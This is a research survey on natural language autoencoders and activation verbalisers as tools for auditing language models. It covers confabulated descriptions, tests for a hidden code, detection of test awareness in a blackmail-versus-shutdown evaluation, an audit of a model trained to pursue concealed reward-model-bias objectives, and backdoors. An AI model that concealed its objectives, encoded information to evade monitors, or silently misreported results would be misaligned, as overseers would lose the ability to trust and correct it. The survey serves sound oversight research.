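Chalnev also compared the descriptions with probes on six yes-or-no tasks. GPT-5 read each description and answered the question, while the probe read the activation directly. The table gives the accuracy on four of the tasks, using the last token's activation.

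| Task | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes did better on all six tasks. Accuracy on the language task rose to 78.5% when Chalnev added text in other languages to the training data, so part of the failure came from training only on English. But a 128-token description cannot hold everything in an activation, and the verbaliser has no information about which part a user will want. Chalnev concludes that someone who already knows what question they want to answer should train a probe.

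Chalnev also suspected that the warm start determines what the second stage teaches. The reconstructor would learn to work from whatever the verbaliser first produces, either descriptions of the activation or guesses at the original text, and would then reward more of the same.

### Why a good score does not require a true description

The loss measures only how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation, so any text that leads to an accurate reconstruction will do, even if it is false or unreadable. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without a warm start, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

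A verbaliser could also score well by copying the passage the target model was reading. The 500-token limit rules out a complete copy, since training uses longer passages, but the descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences. A user learns nothing about the model from a copied sentence, because she already has the text.

Readable and relevant descriptions can still be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description that makes two claims, that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs to recover the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if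 the new words changed the reconstruction. A description can therefore score well by identifying an activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does.

### Tests for a hidden code

The Alignment Research Center had warned in 2022 that a reporter might encode hidden information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the verbaliser had encoded hidden information in particular words or their order, these changes should destroy it and the FVE should drop sharply. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow over training.

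Two other changes, removing claims that contradicted each other and compressing the description into two or three sentences, reduced the FVE a lot. Both also remove ordinary information, so a large drop doesn't show that there was a hidden code. However, the gap may have widened late in training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce such a code.

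A test by another researcher supports this. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a separate model reword the descriptions from one released autoencoder while keeping every claim. Rewording did only 2.1% as much damage as swapping in the description of a different activation. The rewording model belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the verbaliser, so it might share some of the verbaliser's tendencies.

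These tests can detect a code that depends on a description's wording, but not one that depends on which claims it makes. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote about Sarah and marbles when the text was about Alice and apples. The reconstructor could learn the substitution, and could still decode the description after it was paraphrased or translated into French, because it would still be about Sarah and marbles. But a person reading the description would be misled about the text's subject.

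Writing quality declined steadily over training, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected because nothing rewards good writing. Part of the decline may be avoidable. Their reward uses the logarithm of the reconstruction error, and in informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the text was better written and more coherent at the same FVE. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small length penalty shortened descriptions by 28% with almost no change in FVE, and a penalty twice as large shortened them by about 40% and lowered FVE by 0.015.

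### True themes and false details

Some claims in a description are about the text the target model was reading, so anyone can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions and compare them with the text. About 64% of the claims about themes were right, but only 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Most false claims were at least related to the text's subject.

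The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect the false-claim rate to fall. They found that deleting a single true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and that deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both effects were too noisy for the reconstructor to reliably check any particular claim.

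Šekrst and Geld suggest that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the truth, not to whether it is true. A false claim about the right dynasty moves the reconstruction towards the correct region, so it receives part of the reward that a true claim would receive. This would explain both the order of the effects and the flat rate, since training would then do little to correct claims that are nearly right.

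Denamganaï tested this more directly by reconstructing an activation from different descriptions and checking which reconstruction was closer to the original. The correct description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then made altered versions of the correct description that changed a single claim, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright", and kept 96 to 98% of the wording. The correct description did better than these only 60.2% of the time, which could easily be luck given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points.

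The experiment assumes that the verbaliser's original claim was true. If that claim was also a confabulation, the experiment compared two false claims, and even a reconstructor that could tell true claims from false ones would not be expected to favour either. The result is therefore weaker evidence about truth than it first appears, but it shows that a small change in a description may hardly affect the score.

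Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens, which they found are more likely to be true. These rules come from claims about the text, and nobody knows whether they also hold for claims about what the model is planning or believes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the same warning and advises confirming findings by other methods.

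### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, another group of researchers deliberately corrupted Claude's summaries to test whether reconstruction training would correct the flaws. If it did, the quality of the summaries would matter little. They used Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, but trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. A version trained with unaltered summaries reached an FVE of 0.70.

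For the simplest test, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. They chose it because hardly anyone today could hold this view, so a verbaliser that repeated it would be attributing to Qwen an opinion Qwen almost certainly lacks. After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably ended its descriptions with the sentence. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total, removed it completely.

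They next had Claude express a love of Carthage in the summaries, for example by comparing a list in the text to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". This was almost as easy to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, after 780 steps, two in a thousand did, including one about Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for Carthage.

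The researchers think the remarks disappeared because they wasted space. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is always the same gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation. The verbaliser scored better by using those tokens for something that varied with the text.

In the main experiment, the false statements varied with the text. The researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write related nonsense that was entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then trained the autoencoder in the usual way.

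To measure the result, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim, giving generous partial credit. They called a claim *plausible* if it was true of the text, since nobody could tell whether it was true of Qwen's computation.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's text | 0.61 | 0.33 |
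| FVE of the pair after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false summaries were a much worse starting point for the reconstructor, but reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in FVE. Even so, 99.3% of the claims in the false-start version were still implausible at the end. A developer who compared only the final FVE values would think the two autoencoders were about equally good, although one made plausible claims about 11 times as often as the other.

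During reinforcement learning, the normal version's share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds while its reconstructions improved. The training that removed the mention of Carthage also removed true statements, presumably because other words helped the reconstructor more.

### Why false claims can reconstruct well

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an activation depends heavily on the token it belongs to. In the textile example, Claude invented everything about the workshop but correctly gave the last word as "wheat".

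*Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this. The open models' descriptions usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. Deleting that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two made very little difference. The researchers who ran the Carthage tests also trained a version whose warm-start summaries contained only the last paragraph. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, close to the normal version's 0.70.

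The other explanation is that the false claims carry information. Claude invented different things for passages on different subjects, so the reconstructor could learn which inventions go with which subjects. The researchers compare this with *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on lists containing only numbers from a second model picks up that model's favourite animal. The false claims would then work like the Sarah-and-marbles code, which paraphrasing cannot detect.

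One measurement fits this second explanation. After the warm start, the verbaliser's prediction error was 1.43 on Claude's false summaries and 1.39 on the normal ones. It could therefore predict the false summaries from Qwen's activations nearly as well as the normal ones, as one would expect if the falsehoods followed a pattern. The researchers found this result surprising and did not explain it. Both explanations may be partly right.

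A later, quicker experiment by one of them required the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of summarising it. When the reconstructor received the exact tokens, the FVE was 0.81, but the verbaliser recovered them so poorly that the pair reached only 0.19 after the warm start, compared with 0.35 for a normal version. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to 0.67, the same as the normal version in that experiment. The finished verbaliser invented passages that often had the right subject or tone and usually the right last word. Three very different styles of text (summaries, falsehoods and imitation quotations) therefore ended with almost the same FVE.

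### How far the result applies to larger models

All these experiments used one small and fairly old model and a fifth of Anthropic's documents, so they may exaggerate the problem. Even the normal version made far fewer true claims than the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy was 24% on details and 64% on themes. The two sets of figures come from different judges and different ways of dividing up claims, but grading alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The rate of false claims also stayed flat in Anthropic's training but rose in the Qwen experiments.

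*Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests two reasons for the gap. A more capable model makes a more capable verbaliser, and Anthropic trained the Claude versions with a different, unpublished reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither reason involves better reconstruction, and the Opus autoencoder's FVE was lower than the small Qwen version's, at 0.61 compared with 0.70. FVE therefore cannot be used to compare how true different models' descriptions are.

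Nobody has reported an experiment with a false warm start on a model as large as Opus. A more capable reconstructor might use true statements better and so reward them more, or it might decode false ones better. Until someone runs that experiment, the accuracy of the Claude descriptions could come from reconstruction training, from the summaries Claude wrote for the warm start, or from the verbaliser's general ability to guess what a text is about.

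### Replies and later variants

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosts autoencoders for two open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, where they called confabulation a significant shortcoming and asked other researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game. The Carthage experiments show why such tests have to measure something other than reconstruction.

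Several researchers have tried to change what training rewards. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an informal post, rewards the verbaliser for passing a fact check as well as for reconstruction. According to the post, the verbaliser then learns to make true claims while still preserving the information that the reconstructor needs. But a fact check can cover only claims that somebody can verify, and these are mostly about the text. A verbaliser might become accurate about the text but still invent the model's intentions, and its accuracy on checkable claims would make the inventions more convincing.

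Denamganaï proposes rewarding the pair when a true description scores higher than a rival that differs in one claim. This would reward the verbaliser for including details that rule out close alternatives, which reconstruction alone does not do. But someone has to know which description is true, so the proposal again requires labels. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the task into two stages and trains with preferences between outputs. It reports that a model with four billion weights described larger models' activations better than verbalisers made from those models, so a verbaliser may not have to be a copy of its target.

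*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders, without retraining, on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. An auditor who has an autoencoder for the original model could therefore use it to examine a fine-tuned version, which could help avoid the blind spots of activation oracles trained on the suspect model's own activations.

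Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbaliser the difference between two models' activations, using models that had learned to keep a secret word in the game Taboo. For most of these models, the descriptions revealed the word. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, including on Taboo models held out of training. The verbaliser handled subtraction less well. When the researchers added some word activations and subtracted another to form an analogy, the descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy but rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

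## Tests of whether descriptions report what the model computes (2025 to 2026)

The reader may get a claim about what the target model was planning or suspected from the activation, or may guess it from what it could recover of the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether descriptions contain *privileged* information, which can be obtained from a model's internal state but not through ordinary prompting.

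### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues began with the six kinds of factual question that Pan and colleagues used to test the LatentQA decoder, such as which currency a country uses. In the usual test, the target model processes the country's name, and the reader receives its activations and the question. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which an ordinary copy of the model received the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average accuracy for two target models.

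| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The decoder never receives the text, so it must get something from the activations, but the country's name is enough to answer these questions. A good score is therefore no evidence that a reader reports anything about the target model beyond its input.

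Li and colleagues also checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for this to work. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million short passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and gave the reconstructed texts and the questions to an ordinary copy. Its answers were right about 64% of the time on average, the same as the decoder's. The decoder could therefore have reached its score just by recovering the text and answering with facts learned in training.

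### Facts that only one model knows

To distinguish reading from guessing, an experimenter needs facts that the target model has learned and the reader has not. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented biographies, for this purpose and fine-tuned target models on three versions of it. In the first, people's details fit their names, so a reader could often guess a person's country from the name. The second shuffled the details among the people, and the third used made-up names and details. Karvonen and colleagues later used PersonaQA to test activation oracles.

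The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. It failed even though the target model had learned the made-up facts. With activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the readers gave the original answers more often than the ones the model had learned, so they seem to have guessed from the names.

The scores may also have been low because the activations did not contain the facts in an easily readable form. In a follow-up with 200 made-up people and at most ten possible answers per question, a probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The decoder did about as well as the probe once Li and colleagues had taught it the same facts.

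The reverse experiment is harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues trained the reader on the made-up facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on them. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but the LatentQA decoder gave the made-up answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, so those answers must have come from the decoder itself.

These experiments used two early methods and models with eight billion weights, though later activation oracles also missed most of the facts in PersonaQA. Li and colleagues suggest a further test using inputs that the two models answer differently, to see whether the reader changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

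### Steering with an edited description

Natural language autoencoders allow a different kind of test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description back into an activation. If a description reports a plan, editing the plan should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally writes a second line ending in "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit.

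They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor produced one activation from the original text and one from the edited text. They took the difference between the two, *Δ*, and added it to Claude's own activation *h* at the line break:

*new h = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|*

The constant *α* sets the size of the change relative to the length of *h*. With *α* at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

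This shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a change that affects Claude's writing. It is weaker evidence that Claude had planned the rabbit, because a change that made "mouse" more likely could have the same effect even if Claude had no plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore designed a second test in which the edited word would not appear in the answer.

Researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector of the same kind, and it still always answered with a number.

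The second test is better evidence that the description's meaning, and not just its wording, affects Claude's choice. But the formula was in the prompt, so a person who read the prompt could have written the same description. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In another case, the descriptions contained information that would have been hard to guess from the prompt. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the reply began. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such conversations they examined, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the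 coming reply far more often than any other foreign language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found such examples, so the descriptions had pointed to a real fault. However, the verbaliser also began as a copy of a Claude model, so it might have learned the same false association from the same data.

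### Suspicion of being tested

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. In one run, Claude declined and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

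To measure this suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced a description for each of 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript. A separate language model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and one that did was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97% of them.

This rule is sensitive to rare mistakes. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts, so the method had to be checked on real use. It flagged 2 of 50 conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

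They then made three comparisons in which Claude's suspicion should change in a known direction:

- **Tests and real use.** The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a suspicion in its output.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed the difference between Claude's activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a similar prompt that did not. Adding this difference increased the measured suspicion on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced it.
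- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, but several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The first and third comparisons change the text, so they do not rule out guessing. A verbaliser that recovered an exam question from the activation could write "evaluation" whether or not Claude suspected one, and would write it less often if the question looked like an ordinary request. Steering is a better control because the prompt stays the same. When the researchers add a direction that means "this is a test", the verbaliser may just detect what they added. The drop after they subtract the direction is more informative, because it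 suggests that the original descriptions depended on something already in Claude's activations.

The blackmail test was an exception, because the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the transcripts did. It was also the only evaluation on which Claude wrote about its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the result to having sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand. Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a score of 20% does not mean that Claude thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

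### Finding the cause of a planted fault

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions help an auditor discover what is wrong with a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught this version of Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

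The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the audited model, and in different runs it could also use an autoencoder's descriptions, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to show that the audited model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it tended to put chocolate in recipes. Another Claude model graded the reports, using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

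Agents that were limited to talking to the suspect model and reading descriptions could find the cause without any training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. A typical successful agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, although the researchers had trained it on the same kind of general text.

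The descriptions also helped agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, because those agents found the fictional study almost immediately. The descriptions also did not help agents find many more of the individual biases.

The autoencoder's training text did not mention the fictional study, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the suspect, which had already learned about it. The verbaliser might have recognised a chocolate recipe and supplied the study from memory, much as Li and colleagues' reader supplied made-up facts. This would matter less to an auditor than in Li and colleagues' case, because the verbaliser inherited its memory from the suspect. But the description would then show only what the suspect had learned, not what it was computing when it added the chocolate.

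A difference between two layers suggests that the activation did matter, since a verbaliser that relied only on its memory would probably have produced similar descriptions for both. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network. Autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Earlier researchers had also found signs of the general idea at the middle layer and not at later ones.

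### Competition problems answered at once

An auditor can learn a lot from a phrase like "reward model bias", but describing a calculation requires exact numbers and the links between them. In 2026, another group of researchers tested whether descriptions contain these. They gave three open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) about 900 problems from mathematics contests for American middle schools and Hungarian high schools, and made the models answer without writing any steps.

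Any working therefore had to happen inside the network. The public autoencoder for each model described the activation at the last token before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions. Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so the researchers looked most closely at the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45.

| What the description contains | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
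|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, perhaps among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Qwen's descriptions were much less useful than the other two models'. One of Gemma's best descriptions, for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), gave the general formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. More often, the descriptions gave only part of the working. One problem asked how many bottles of water 12 scouts and 3 leaders need if each person needs three. The description included the total of 15 people but not the addition that produces it. For the number of diagonals in an octagon, the description gave the general formula and the answer but no intermediate values.

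Gemma gave 763 wrong answers across the whole collection, and only two descriptions included a reasonably convincing explanation of an error.

### Why guessing remained possible

Even the better descriptions might be guesses. Someone who knows the problem and the answer can usually invent plausible steps between them, and this is easier when the answer is right. We would therefore expect higher scores for right answers whether the descriptions were guessed or read from the model's internals.

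The researchers tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem and ten examples of real descriptions, without seeing any activations. A single imitation usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten imitations did about as well. The reconstruction scores were therefore no evidence that the real descriptions contained working that Sonnet could not have made up.

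An activation oracle for another model, Qwen3 8B, showed clearer signs of guessing. Given Qwen's activations for the text of a problem, the oracle could reliably write a neat solution that led to the correct answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was apparently recovering the problem from the activations and solving it, not reporting what Qwen had done.

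One of the two convincing mistakes shows how easily a description can mislead. The problem asked for the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited the mention of Carmichael numbers out of the description and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

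This evidence that the description had found the cause is weaker than it looks, because Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. The steering evidence is also weak. Steering with the problem's own vector corrected 11 of 65 wrong answers, while steering with the vector from a different, randomly chosen problem corrected 10. It seems that almost any disturbance was sometimes enough to move Gemma to the right answer.

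Steering experiments therefore need a strict control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their "penalty" edit with a random vector, but a vector from an unrelated edited description would have been a stricter control.

The autoencoders may not be responsible for all of the low scores. Models of this size may do little step-by-step reasoning inside the network, and some answers may be guesses. Gemma may also compute its answer after the layer that the autoencoder reads, in which case even a perfect description of that layer might not contain the answer. In a preliminary test, probes on the last layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time, but probes on the autoencoder's layer did no better than always guessing "1".

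### Themes and calculations

The results for Claude and for the open models are compatible, because a broad theme changes an activation much more than a detail of a calculation does. In the earlier example, an average squared error of 0.15 gave an FVE of 0.7 because the activations had a variance of 0.5. If the activations for several versions of one arithmetic problem had a variance of only 0.05, the same error would give an FVE of 1 − 0.15/0.05 = −2. The autoencoder could still distinguish arithmetic from Korean history, but its reconstructions of the arithmetic activations would be less accurate than using their average.

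The mathematics researchers found something similar with a problem that asks how many cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar at 24 cents each. They made versions with different prices. For all three models, the average activation across these versions was closer to the original activations than the autoencoder's reconstructions were. Gemma's reconstructions still varied with the price to some extent, Llama's less so, and Qwen's hardly at all. Gemma's description of the original problem correctly mentioned prices, division and the answer 4, but described dividing a dollar by 25 cents and left out the soup.

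Qwen's reconstructions were worse than the average even across entirely different problems. A later calculation showed that much of this error was the same for every problem. After correction for this shared error, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions were better than the average. The autoencoder could therefore distinguish between the problems, but this does not show that it could distinguish between prices.

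A model's suspicion that it is being tested is more like a theme than a calculation. It can influence many tokens of a response, whereas an intermediate number in a calculation may be present at only one token and in a few layers. An auditor can also compare how often suspicion appears across hundreds of descriptions, so individual errors matter less.

The size of the model may matter too. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used the calculator but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. This is a single case, but it suggests that descriptions of larger models can sometimes recover a specific number.

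### What a model can put into words

A description may also miss something because the model does not represent it in a form that corresponds to words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to how people can describe a plan they are making but not the brain activity that keeps them upright. The research behind it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured which parts of an activation a model can report.

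The researchers calculated how a small change in an activation at one layer affects the model's final activation, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand passages to remove anything specific to one text. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer, and apart from a rescaling step, an activation *h* gives each word the score

*word scores = W × J × h*

where *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next word. The highest scores belong to words that the activation makes the model inclined to say, now or later. This calculation, the *Jacobian lens*, involves no second language model that could add guesses of its own.

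Each word has a direction in the activation, and only about 25 of these directions are usually active at once. Together they make up what the researchers call the *J-space*. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but verbal reports depend on it. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced its representation of that item with another, for example soccer with rugby. The new item reached Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the part of the representation inside the J-space, and in 5% when they changed only the far larger part outside it.

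The J-space also contains silent reasoning steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal as a spider, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

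Arithmetic steps appear there too, but not all at the same depth. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49. The number 21 became the top word about 71% of the way through the network, and 49 only in the final layers. An autoencoder that reads a single layer two-thirds of the way through would read too early to find any of the three, if it depended on the same signal. This could explain some of the missing steps in the mathematics test, although the open models tested there may work differently.

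Results from the lens support some of the autoencoder findings. During safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". These results make it more likely that the suspicion and the hidden motive were present in the activations and were not only a verbaliser's guesses.

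They also show that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description includes the part of the activation that matters most for the model's reasoning. If the J-space holds at most 10% of the variance, an autoencoder trained by reconstruction could miss all of it and still have an FVE of about 0.9, which is higher than any of Anthropic's autoencoders reached.

Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another task, Claude broke lines of text at about the right width, although no character count appeared in the lens. The count appeared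 only when a question required it.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Replacing number words often failed to change the answer, which may mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or that the lens uses the wrong directions for them.

A verbaliser receives the whole activation, and training rewards it for describing the parts outside the J-space too, so it might describe things that the target model could not report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure how much it can add in this way. They give the example of a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when researchers can detect it by analysing the activations directly, and a verbaliser built from the same model might not be able to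 name it either.

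## Whether feedback can make a predictor honest: formal work of 2026

Tests on a finished model can expose a false description, but they cannot show that training will lead to honest answers on questions nobody can check. The arguments about this in 2021 and 2022 were thought experiments. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem with definitions and theorems, using the model that answers questions about weather reports as their main example.

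### A diagram of who observes what

They use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect variables. A circle is a chance event, a square is a decision, and a diamond is the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow into a square means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before deciding. Other arrows show direct influence.

In the weather diagram, a circle for sunshine has arrows to circles for measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed. These measurements and the question have arrows to a square for the model's answer. The score depends on the question, the measurements and the answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the score, because the developers have no record of the sunshine.

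A variable is *latent* for a person or model if no arrow runs from it to their decision. Sunshine is latent for both the model and the developers here. A variable can also be latent for the developers alone, if the model has an extra instrument.

The diagram also shows how a change in one circle affects others. If the weather reports start to come from a hotter country, the probabilities in the temperature circle change, which affects the circles further along the arrows. Friedl and colleagues call each such set of probabilities a *distribution*, and training covers only some of the possible distributions. They call an agent *robustly capable* if it follows the best policy under every distribution. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the score depends on readings from another station. A robustly capable model that has learned of the fault would ignore the gauge and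 estimate the wind from the other measurements.

### Honest answers and true answers

The agent also has its own model of the world, which may contain mistakes. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world. The answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more likely:

*Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every other value y′*

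*Pr_A* stands for the probabilities in the agent's model. By this definition, an agent gives the same honest answer, "yes", whether it is 51% or 99% sure of sunshine.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he follows them in a case where they are wrong, his decision is honest but false. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks they took bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, but his mistake comes from a bad model of the world rather than from missing information.

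### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Suppose an infallible video review checks every decision and the referee earns a point for each correct one. He earns the most points, on average, by making the decision he thinks is most likely to be correct, which is the honest one. Correct feedback therefore rewards honesty even when the agent is sometimes wrong.

Under stronger conditions, honest and truthful policies are exactly the same. The agent's observations must be enough to identify the true value of *Y*, and the agent must be capable enough. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which states that if an agent's score is close to the best possible under a wide range of distributions, its probabilities must be close to the real ones, and the gap shrinks as its score approaches the best possible. If the observations identify the true value of *Y*, the real probability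 of that value is 1. An agent whose probabilities are off by at most 0.3 would then give the true value at least 0.7 and every other value at most 0.3, so its best guess would be right.

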